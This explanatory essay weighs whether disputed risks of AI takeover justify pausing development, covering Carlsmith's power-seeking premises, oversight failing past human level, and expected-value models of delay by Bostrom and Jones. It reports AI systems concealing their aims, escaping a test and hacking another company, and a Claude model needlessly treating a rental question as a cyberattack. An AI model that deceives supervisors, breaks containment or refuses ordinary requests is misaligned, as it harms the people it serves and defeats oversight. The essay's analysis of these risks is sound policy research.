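# Whether disputed technical risks can justify restraining AI development

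## What is disputed and what would be restrained

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence (AI) that would outperform people at almost every intellectual task. No such system exists yet, and experts disagree about whether building one would lead to a catastrophe, which here means an irreversible disaster on a global scale, such as human extinction or permanent loss of control over AI. Irreversibility matters most in that definition because no amount of money could later restore what was lost.

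A developer about to train a more capable model can proceed, slow down or stop, and a government can push it towards any of the three. Waiting for researchers to settle their disputes does not avoid the choice, because development continues unless someone halts it. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an October essay for TIME, puts the chance that "we all die" from smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, though he does not claim the figure is precise. Irving was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. He argues that several basic disputes about AI safety will probably stay open until it is too late to change course, and that the time to pause is therefore now. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, make a similar argument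 about timing. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the book's companion site, If Anyone Builds It, warns that nobody may know the date until the international community can no longer act.

In both cases, the premise does not fully support the conclusion. If a dispute will outlast the decision, someone has to choose under uncertainty, whether they restrain development or let it proceed. The case for restraint needs further support, beginning with a reason to take the danger seriously.

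### The loss-of-control argument

Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, defines the feared outcome, an AI takeover, as one in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions on Earth as humans do now. Anyone who tried to stop them, he says, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano co-invented a training technique that made ChatGPT possible and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026.

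The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the route to such an outcome into six premises. By 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, systems that make plans and carry them out.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Building aligned agents, whose aims match what people intended, will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
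4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The fourth premise rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that resources and continued operation will usually help a system achieve its final goal, whatever that goal is. Irving told the podcast 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that this is more or less what planning consists of, and developers train their models hard to plan. His TIME essay lists four skills that would be enough to kill everyone. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises them as hacking, persuasion, concealing thoughts from humans, and planning and coordination between agents. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) names a separate precondition, situational awareness, which means that the system knows it is an AI and whether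 it is in training or in use. Without that knowledge, a misaligned system could hardly behave well under test and differently afterwards.

Critics dispute different premises. The psychologist Steven Pinker disputes premise 1, objecting that intelligence is not a single quantity of power that one can extrapolate from animals to people to superintelligence. He also argues that any intelligent system can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent again, and that his argument relies only on this. That answers the doubt about premise 1 fairly well. Pinker's point about experiment is a stronger objection to premise 5, since a system that had to wait for physical experiments might gain power slowly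 enough for people to notice. It applies less to hacking and persuasion, which require no laboratory.

One objection to Premise 4 is that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill anyone. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that this was his main argument in early 2025. He now counts his old arguments among those that come to mind first and have well-known rejoinders, though he remains undecided about the risk. One rejoinder, which appears in Irving's interview, is that a system that took over the world while playing a role would do as much damage as one that meant it. Premise 4 concerns what systems do, so a sceptic has to show why they would not act as if they had such goals.

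Irving's interviewer reports a reason of that kind from Rohin Shah, a former colleague of Irving's at Google DeepMind. Shah argues that developers mostly train models on tasks that last a week or perhaps a month. A takeover cannot bring a reward in so short a time, so training will not teach it. Irving answers that a plan lasting years may consist of steps that each take less than a week. He allows that models' poor long-term planning might still save everyone, by luck.

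These critics do not challenge premises 2 and 6. Carlsmith gave each premise a credence, the probability that a person assigns to a claim. Two commuters waiting for the same bus might give it a 70% and a 40% chance of being late, though neither has measured anything. Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5%.

Multiplying the six probabilities turns moderate differences over each premise into a large difference in the total. A reader who gives every premise 60%, each time granting the premises before it, arrives at 0.6⁶, or about 5%. A second reader who gives every premise 90% arrives at 53%, more than ten times as high, even though both readers think each premise is more likely than not. One firm objection is also enough to bring the total down. A third reader who gives five premises 90% but allows only 1% for power-seeking arrives at 0.6%. That objection lowers the risk only along this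 route, and other routes to catastrophe would need their own estimates.

### Why tests on weaker systems may not settle it

Irving doubts that testing will settle disagreements about how AI systems behave soon enough, because of what he calls a "phase shift". Developers can test only existing systems, which are still weaker than people in important respects, so people can check much of their work. Once a system surpasses its supervisors, they can no longer reliably tell a good answer from a convincing one, and the training signal that made earlier systems behave well may stop working. Any decision about restraining these more capable systems must therefore rely on evidence from weaker ones.

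The leading companies plan to cross it by training models to have a good character, using models to help supervise other models (scalable oversight), and monitoring the results closely. Irving thinks this combination could work but has seen no strong argument that it will. He traces the disagreement to 2018 or 2019, when he and Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, sketched it on blackboards at OpenAI. Amodei expected that a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew. Irving was less sure, and his later experience with Sparrow, a DeepMind model of about 2022, did not reassure him. The team had trained Sparrow to answer factual questions without racism. When they trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions without racism but readily wrote racist poems.

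Sparrow was a weak model by present standards, and stronger models may generalise more reliably from one domain to another. Irving partly concedes this, but he gives the counterexample of a recent Claude model that treated a question about his rental contract as a possible cyberattack. His example shows that generalisation still fails, though sometimes in the cautious direction, but neither this anecdote nor the one about Sparrow settles much.

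Beth Barnes's experiment at OpenAI gives better support. Pairs of people debated the answer to a physics problem, one arguing honestly and the other dishonestly, before a judge who did not know the answer. The dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and tangled that neither debater could find the flaw. Barnes had fixed earlier weaknesses in the procedure but could not fix this one, and Irving says that researchers still have no good solution. This problem matters because some forms of scalable oversight rely on the honest side having the advantage.

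The same experiment also limits what Irving can claim. Using only human volunteers, it revealed an obstacle to supervising superintelligence, so work on weaker systems can reveal some dangers in advance. Resolution, the research organisation he co-founded, plans more small experiments and mathematical models to find such dangers early. The phase shift is itself a conjecture, because if there are no data from beyond human level, none can show that behaviour changes there. Failing a test can therefore count strongly against a method, while passing one is weaker evidence that the method can be trusted in a more capable system. Reed, who interviewed Irving, also notes in his summary that a team whose experiment yields a weak model tries again, whereas a serious enough alignment failure may leave no second attempt.

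### Three kinds of dispute

The philosopher Richard Chappell complains in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* that he often cannot tell what colleagues mean when they dismiss AI risk. They may think the risk is negligible, or that people should ignore it even though it is not. Evidence could change only the first opinion. People dispute three separate things: how the technology works, how probable a catastrophe is, and how to value the possible outcomes.

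The quarrels over generalisation, planning and power-seeking concern how the technology works. Experiments bear on them, subject to the limits just described.

People who have read all the same experiments can still disagree about probabilities. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites nine forecasters who in 2023 gave a 30.5% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200. The forecasters' number is higher, but it covers a much longer period, so Hubinger's implies a higher hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it has not happened yet. Spread evenly, his figure implies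 a hazard of a little over 1% a year and theirs about 0.2%. The danger would probably be concentrated around the arrival of very capable systems, and the two events differ slightly, but ranking the forecasts by their headline numbers is still misleading.

Some researchers doubt that any such figure has a foundation. They see a case of deep uncertainty, in which no single probability for an outcome can be defended. The parents of a newborn, for example, could name a chance that the child will one day work in a trade that does not yet exist, but they have no record or model that favours 20% over 60%. Christiano says that no quantitative model or class of comparable events supplies a probability of AI takeover, so any figure is somebody's opinion. His own is roughly 50% if developers build as fast and as easily as they can. In an interview quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading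 AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but also said that nobody knows how to estimate the probability.

Irving's 50% is also open to dispute. According to Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, he told the British Express that for years he could say only "10–90%", and then decided that the honest course was to take the middle. The width of that range is more informative than its midpoint, and a sceptic can reject the range itself. In a passage quoted by The Irish Times, the philosopher Carissa Véliz takes the spread of forecasts as a sign that "we are clueless". Yet she also suspects that the lowest forecasts are nearest the truth, which is itself a judgement of probability.

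People who agree on the facts can still disagree because of their values. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) sets Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who fears that superintelligence built with current methods would go "catastrophically wrong", against Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who considers takeover fears overblown and names "capture and centralized control of AI" as the biggest danger. They disagree partly about probability. But someone who shared Scher's estimates could still refuse a remedy that handed control of AI to a few governments or firms, because they value dispersed power. Véliz also raises a question of fairness that no laboratory result will settle: the people who carry most of the risk are not the ones deciding whether to take it.

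### Forms of restraint

Restraint means any deliberate limit on AI development, from a slower pace to a ban. People who argue about "a pause" often have in mind measures that differ in whom they bind, what they limit, and what ends them.

| Form | Who is bound | What it limits | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | One developer, or several that agree | Making systems more capable | The developers' own decision, or a set date |
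| Pacing | One developer or many | The speed of capability gains | Nothing fixed; the permitted speed rises as safety work advances |
| Halt on a trigger | Whoever committed to it in advance | Whatever the commitment names, such as a training run | New safeguards, or evidence that the finding was wrong |
| Moratorium | Every developer under a law or agreement | The activities that the law or agreement names | Stated conditions |
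| Ban | Everyone under a law or treaty | A whole class of systems | Repeal only |

A trigger is a finding, named in advance, that obliges a developer or government to halt or add safeguards.

Even people who accept that some models are dangerous disagree about who should be restrained. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US President's council of science advisers, argues that companies with dangerous unreleased models should slow themselves down instead of asking government to intervene, according to Business Today. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also wants each company to set its own pace, and NDTV quotes him as saying that companies face liability for harm and so have a strong incentive to prevent it. That reasoning suits harms that leave courts working and companies able to pay damages, but it does little for a catastrophe. By contrast, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government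 in July 2026 to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development.

Irving wants governments to prepare for more than one level of action. Any country acting alone can strengthen its defences against cyberattacks or engineered diseases. This is not restraint, because it limits nobody's development. When a developer comes close to training a very dangerous model, a pause of at least a few months would let it move resources from capabilities to safety and adopt safer training methods, even ones that run two to ten times slower. A treaty could extend the slowdown to several countries and make it last longer.

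The activity a measure restricts can matter as much as who must comply. A halt to training leaves existing models in use, and Irving expects society to keep learning to exploit them for years, though he admits that stronger models would do more. Limits on release, by contrast, leave developers free to train new models and run them internally. This is the case under the US government's voluntary arrangement for intelligence agencies to screen advanced models before release. But models can cause harm before they are released. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing, one of them unreleased, broke out of the test and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

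The terms for ending a restraint are the hardest part to write well. A pause with a fixed end date is simple to check, but it expires whether or not anyone has learned anything. A moratorium that lasts until researchers agree that superintelligence is safe avoids that problem, but if Irving is right that the central disputes will stay open, the condition may never be met, and the moratorium would then become a ban that nobody voted for. Its drafters would need conditions that people on both sides could agree had been met, even while disagreeing about the level of risk.

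### Why the question became pressing in 2026

The Hugging Face attack gave the dispute a concrete example, and Anthropic and Meta soon acknowledged that their AI tools had carried out hacks. On September 3 OpenAI launched its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that as models become more capable, it gets harder to understand exactly what they can do. Five days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives", and Hubinger published his estimate the next day. By mid-September Amodei had called for a slower pace, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI had backed him. President Trump called the alarm a "hoax", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed the idea of a pause.

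## Weighing delay by expected value

Two people who think catastrophe equally likely can still disagree about delay, because delay has downsides too. The usual way to weigh these against the risk of catastrophe is to compare expected values, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. For example, if a farmer's crop is worth €10,000 and has a 10% chance of being destroyed by hail, its expected value is €9,000. Netting that cut the chance to 4% would raise the expected value to €9,600, so it would be worth buying at any price below €600. The same calculation works for AI if someone can put numbers on the outcomes, but some researchers think nobody can do that honestly.

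### The break-even rule

Give success, meaning superintelligence that works as intended, a value of 1, and catastrophe a value of 0. If a developer launches now at a risk p of catastrophe, the expected value is 1 − p. Suppose that a delay would lower the risk to q. It would also cost a share c of the value of success, since the benefits would come later and some people would die before they came. The expected value of waiting is (1 − q)(1 − c), so waiting is better when

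(1 − q)(1 − c) > 1 − p

or, after rearranging,

c < (p − q) / (1 − q).

The fraction on the right is the largest share of the value of success worth losing to a delay. A delay that lowers the risk from 10% to 8% is worthwhile if it reduces that value by less than 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%. A delay that lowers the risk from 2% to 1.6% is worthwhile only if it reduces the value by less than 0.004/0.984, or about 0.4%. Both delays remove a fifth of the risk, but the first removes five times as many percentage points and so justifies a little over five times the loss.

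| Risk now | Risk after the delay | Reduction in points | Largest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 0.4 | 0.4% |
| 5% | 3% | 2 | 2.1% |
| 10% | 8% | 2 | 2.2% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 0.5 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 48% | 2 | 3.8% |

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% but expects a delay to reduce it by only half a percentage point should be willing to give up less for that delay than someone who expects it to lower the risk from 5% to 3%. So neither Irving's 50% nor Carlsmith's 5% is enough to settle whether a pause is justified without an estimate of what the pause would achieve.

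The size of the risk still matters somewhat. A risk of 1% can't be reduced by two percentage points. When the risk is very high, success is unlikely, so even a delay that greatly reduces the value of success loses little expected value. Reducing the risk from 90% to 88% justifies a delay that gives up almost 17% of the value of success.

The rule makes other simplifications. If the catastrophe were worse than extinction, for instance permanent servitude, its value would be negative, and a delay could be justified even if it did more harm. Waiting is also dangerous while existing systems stay in use. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a month of delay is justified only if the benefit of what researchers learn exceeds the harm expected from existing systems during that month. The number c is the hardest to agree on, because it depends on who loses by waiting and how much.

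### Bostrom's surgery analogy

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) measures the harm of delay in lives lost. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He therefore rejects the comparison of AI development with Russian roulette and compares it instead to surgery on a heart patient who might die on the operating table but will certainly die before long without the operation. He considers only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

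His simplest model allows two choices, launching immediately or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate the average remaining life is 1/0.0007, or some 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

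(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%.

Bostrom later wrote that he meant only to show that, under his assumptions, superintelligence would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97%, not that such a risk would be acceptable. That limit depends mostly on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would fall to 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life now, it would rise to 67%. Two people who agree about the dangers of AI might therefore tolerate very different risks because they disagree about the future of medicine.

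### How long to wait

In the next model, a developer can also choose to launch later. Until then people die at a constant hazard m₀ of 1/40, or 2.5%, a year. After a successful launch the hazard drops to m₁, which is 1/1,400 a year. Safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe P by a constant proportion each year, at a rate k. Over a short wait, then, safety work adds kP to the chance of success, deaths before the launch take away m₀(1 − P), and the time that people live in the meantime gives back m₁. Waiting stops paying once the gains no longer exceed the loss, which happens when the risk has fallen to

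P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k).

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year (k ≈ 0.105), P* is about 18.6%. A developer who starts at 20% risk should wait about eight months for the risk to fall to that level, and one who starts at 50% should wait 9.4 years. The simplest model's P* of 97% is based on no safety progress (k = 0).

Apart from the small term m₁, this is the break-even rule with a loss of 2.5% for each year of delay. At that rate, lowering the risk from 10% to 8% justifies a delay of about eleven months, and lowering it from 2% to 1.6% justifies about two months.

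Very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting barely reduces the risk, and very fast progress does too because a short wait removes most of it. With a starting risk of 50%, the best choice is to launch at once if the risk falls by 1% a year, wait 9.4 years if it falls by 10%, and wait 1.7 years if it falls by 90%.

The constant 2.5% hazard overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of a world population of about 8 billion. People now alive may well have 40 years left on average, but most of their deaths are decades away, and a constant hazard counts many of them too early. With a hazard of 0.8%, P* drops from 18.6% to about 6%. A developer who starts at 20% would then wait around eleven years instead of eight months. The wait would be somewhat shorter than eleven years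 if the calculation included the rise in the death rate of people now alive as they age.

Bostrom then varies how people value the extra years. The table gives the best length of delay for several starting levels of risk when safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety progress only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Adding a 3% yearly discount | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
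| Adding life twice as good after success | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Adding diminishing value of extra years | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

A discount rate measures how much less people care about a year of life the further away it is. At 3% a year, the centuries that superintelligence might add lose most of their value, so there is much less reason to hurry. For someone who must launch now or never, the same discount lowers the tolerable risk from 97% to about 44%. If success would also make life better, that strengthens the case for launching sooner, because impatient people want the good years to start soon.

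Diminishing value means a tenth extra decade of life matters less than the first. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. Accounting for this lengthens the optimal delays, but only moderately.

These results are more favorable to restraint than the 97% figure suggests. Someone who shares Irving's 50% estimate and expects the risk to fall by 10% a year would wait about seven to eleven years, depending on the row, which is much longer than Irving's minimum of a few months. Many supporters of a pause would still be troubled that the wait ends while the risk of killing everyone is between 15% and 25%.

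### The case for a short, late pause

The calculation so far assumes that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it will improve fastest just after developers obtain artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he does not distinguish sharply from superintelligence, and before they deploy it. Researchers could then study the real system in a controlled setting and even use it to help with safety work.

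*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates the best length for a pause from the starting risk and how quickly that risk falls. In one version, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. The best pause lasts 3.6 months if the starting risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more.

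Those pauses end at 0.3, 1.3 and 6.3 years, when the assumed rate of progress drops. The recommended lengths therefore follow from a schedule that Bostrom defends as plausible but does not base on measurements. Irving's "phase shift" gives a reason to doubt that schedule. After the shift, researchers may learn less from having the real system in the laboratory than Bostrom expects, and a system that conceals its aims could make the risk appear to fall when it had not.

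The same schedule also gives a reason to speed up before AGI arrives. In one case, AGI is ten years away by default, and the risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year in the meantime. If the developer could choose the pace, the best plan would be to skip the ten years, then pause for 1.3 years, and launch 8.7 years ahead of the default date. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It conflicts with Irving's call to pause now, and the disagreement is over whether a year of safety work is worth more before AGI or just after it.

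If ordinary medical research had already cut death rates to the level Bostrom expects after AGI, the best pause starting from a 50% risk would be 6.3 years instead of 1.3. A commenter on the online version of the paper complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom conceded that he had no numbers to add. He thought progress in longevity medicine had been slow so far, but that AI short of full general superintelligence might speed it up.

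Bostrom also warns that real pauses can go wrong. One that comes too early may discredit later ones, and one with an exemption for national security may push the work into the military. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during a halt and cause a sudden jump when it ends, or a temporary halt may become permanent. Another commenter replied that several items on his list describe failed pauses and so don't count against a successful one. But a government can only choose to attempt a pause, so the chance of failure belongs in the calculation. Including it would raise q, c or both in the break-even rule. Bostrom says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

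### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have influenced him most on AI, but he finds the accelerationism in Bostrom's paper abhorrent. He objects that the paper leaves out the enormous number of people who might live in the far future, whom Bostrom's earlier work stressed. He also accuses Bostrom of preparing a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Häggström predicts that if critics attack the recommendations, Bostrom could say that he had only worked out what one moral view implies.

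Bostrom did say something close to this in the online comments, while answering similar objections from the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit and from Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. He wrote that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct. He suggested that it might be one part of a more plausible view, or one caucus in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which rival moral theories share the votes. Ethics may be complicated enough that philosophers have to study one part at a time.

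That is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but not of all the paper's wording. Habryka pointed out that the paper calls surgery the appropriate analogy without saying that this holds only on a person-affecting view. When Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for acceleration, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible and said he had no particular talent for staying "on message".

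Critics also dispute what living people want. Häggström thinks that if you asked ordinary people what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, most would react with disbelief rather than name a figure like 95% or even 1%. Kulveit added that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom had partly anticipated this objection. He argued that caring about one's children favours a later launch while caring about one's ageing parents favours an earlier one, so the two roughly cancel. His argument covers love for living relatives but not the wish that humanity should continue, which he said he would have to discuss in a separate analysis.

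Häggström's strongest objection is that a few people would decide on a launch that puts everyone at risk without their consent, whereas a heart patient decides about her own operation. He thinks a solid majority of the world's eight billion people should agree first, but he does not require unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom replied to Kulveit that one can analyse how a choice would affect people without settling who ought to make it. He added that the process that decides the outcome will probably not be morally ideal in any case.

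Yet Bostrom's own findings make consent more important. He shows that the best launch date differs from person to person, because the old, the sick and the poor gain from an early launch while the young and healthy do better to wait. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favor an earlier date. Any date would therefore help some people and disadvantage others, a conflict that a single patient does not face.

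Measuring outcomes in expected life-years also obscures how deaths are distributed. A commenter noticed that in Bostrom's simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Nearly everyone would reject the second option, even though it leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, even when the numbers match, and that a lottery would leave very unequal outcomes. Both points are fair, but they rely on moral considerations that his models leave out.

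Häggström also feared that the paper would encourage Amodei to press ahead, though Amodei has since called for a slower pace.

### Jones on growth and extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, began with a different benefit. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he supposes that advanced AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g, perhaps 10% a year, and that each year of using it carries a probability δ of ending humanity. Society chooses how many years to run it. Another year is worth the risk as long as

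δ × v < g,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American policymakers' valuations imply about $250,000 for a year of life, and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. If δ is 1%, another year costs 6% and brings 10%, and society should go ahead. If δ is 2%, it costs 12% and society should shut the AI down at once. Jones says openly that he made up both values of δ to illustrate the trade-off.

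As people get richer, v rises, because another television matters less and staying alive to enjoy what they have matters more. How quickly it rises depends on γ, a measure of how fast the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. With δ at 1%, the best choices are these:

| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplies by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
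| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

When γ is 2 or more, wellbeing has an upper limit, however much people consume. In Jones's version with γ at 2, an average American today has a wellbeing of 6, and infinite wealth would raise it to 7. A single gamble for infinite wealth would then justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction, far below Bostrom's 97%. Jones also finds that poorer people have reason to accept more risk, since extra consumption improves their wellbeing more.

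Jones makes an important exception if AI also lengthens lives. Much larger risks can then be worth taking, because the benefits, like the risk, are measured in years of life, and their value does not shrink the way the value of extra consumption does. His results are therefore compatible with Bostrom's. Someone who expects AI mainly to make people rich should be cautious about extinction, but they would have reason to accept much more danger if they expected it to give them centuries of life.

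In Jones's model, AI never becomes safer with time, so a pause gains nothing. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds economic growth from other sources and safety progress during a pause. He corrected the results in August 2025 after finding that a coding error had hidden some cases in which pausing was better than not pausing. This supports the lesson of the break-even rule, because a pause can look worthwhile only in a model where it reduces the risk.

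### Whose lives count

Including future generations does not change Jones's simplest result. Future people would share both the higher living standards and the loss if humanity ended, so population size and the weight on later years cancel out.

Future people make a large difference when the choice is about timing. A person born a century from now loses almost nothing if the launch comes ten years later, but loses everything if the launch kills humanity before then. As more of the value at stake belongs to such people, c shrinks towards zero while the harm of extinction stays the same. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that on an impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live, even very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of extinction.

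Delay still carries some risk, because a nuclear war or an engineered disease could destroy humanity in the meantime. The waiting model can include this risk by replacing the 2.5% death rate with h, the annual risk of extinction from other causes, and treating the years before launch as negligible compared with the whole future. The launch threshold becomes h/(h + k). If h is 0.1% and safety work cuts the AI risk by 10% a year, the threshold is 0.9%. A developer starting from a 20% AI risk should then wait 29 years, compared with eight months if only people alive today count. If h is 1%, the threshold rises to 8.7% and the wait falls to about eight years. Neither value of h is an estimate, but the difference in waiting times shows that someone who cares about the far future has to judge the risk from other threats as well as from AI.

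Concern for future people supports a long delay while the risk from superintelligence is falling. It supports a permanent ban only if that risk stays too high or if other ways of making humanity safe can be found. If other dangers never go away and superintelligence could remove them, giving it up for good would do future people great harm by leaving those dangers in place.

People may also take a position between the two views. A commenter recalculated Bostrom's results for someone willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait before launch grows from eight months to eleven years. That person's life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, a fairly small sacrifice, and the risk at launch drops from 18.6% to about 6%.

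A separate dispute is whether a government should count future people in this way. Habryka argued that this is normal, since governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. He also argued that, on the person-affecting view, any earlier generation should have gambled the whole future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future ones, and may even harm future ones by leaving them debts. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked directly, did not consider extinction uniquely bad.

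This evidence about spending and attitudes shows that people care about the future less than the impersonal view demands but clearly more than not at all, though it cannot show how much they ought to care. Even a little concern has a large effect on the best date, so a government need not fully adopt the impersonal view to prefer a much longer wait than Bostrom's models give.

Longtermism is the view that the far future deserves very great weight. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that democratic governments should not and cannot base policy on it, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They add that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

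In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) writes that the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP every year, depending on how effectively the spending reduces the risk. In most of the cases Jones examines, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even without counting the benefits to future generations.

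Safety spending, however, costs income, whereas on Bostrom's assumptions a delay loses lives that superintelligence would have saved. Someone who counts only living people could therefore consistently support a very large safety budget and oppose a long pause. That position again depends on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, and everything else in Bostrom's waiting model stayed the same, the risk threshold for launching would fall from 18.6% to 6.4%. Starting from a 20% risk, the best wait would then be almost eleven years, even counting only living people.

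## Deciding when no probability can be defended

Expected-value calculations require estimates of the probability of catastrophe if AI development proceeds now and if it is delayed. Under deep uncertainty, nobody can supply estimates that others have to accept. Some opponents of restraint conclude that governments should not restrict AI on the basis of such guesses, while some supporters conclude that governments should restrict it until developers show that it is safe. Both sides need a rule for choosing without agreed probabilities, and the available rules give different answers.

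### The unreliability argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of extinction risk should not guide governments. They say a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that all three fail for AI. They do not object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events.

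One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases, as a car insurer does with past accidents. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but we can't tell from any of these whether developers will lose control of a superintelligence. Another way is to reason from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact because they have seen thousands of small ones and can model how frequency falls with size, but nobody has a model like that for AI.

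That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in late 2022 in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other. Even so, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Superforecasters, who have training and a good record in predicting world events, gave a median estimate of 0.38%.

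Track records can't show whom to trust either. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event, and another knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%. The second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, by one standard scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the first was better.

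Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion about policy also depends on the political principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They accept that this principle puts the burden on one side only, since anyone who wants a restriction must justify the estimate behind it. They want governments to refuse to restrict AI development and to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

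### Inaction also relies on an estimate

A reader commented under the essay that uncertainty affects the arguments both for and against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event. The same reader asked why policies should be required to help if the risk is low but not required to help if it is high.

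A government that decides against a delay also makes an implicit estimate of how much the delay would reduce the risk. Under the break-even rule, its decision is right only if that reduction would be too small to justify the cost of the delay.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that they reject expected value as a guide here, and that coercing people needs more justification than leaving them alone. That is reasonable, but it treats the launch of a superintelligence as if it affected only the developer. Häggström's point about consent applies here too, because the people endangered by a launch could also reasonably reject the beliefs behind it.

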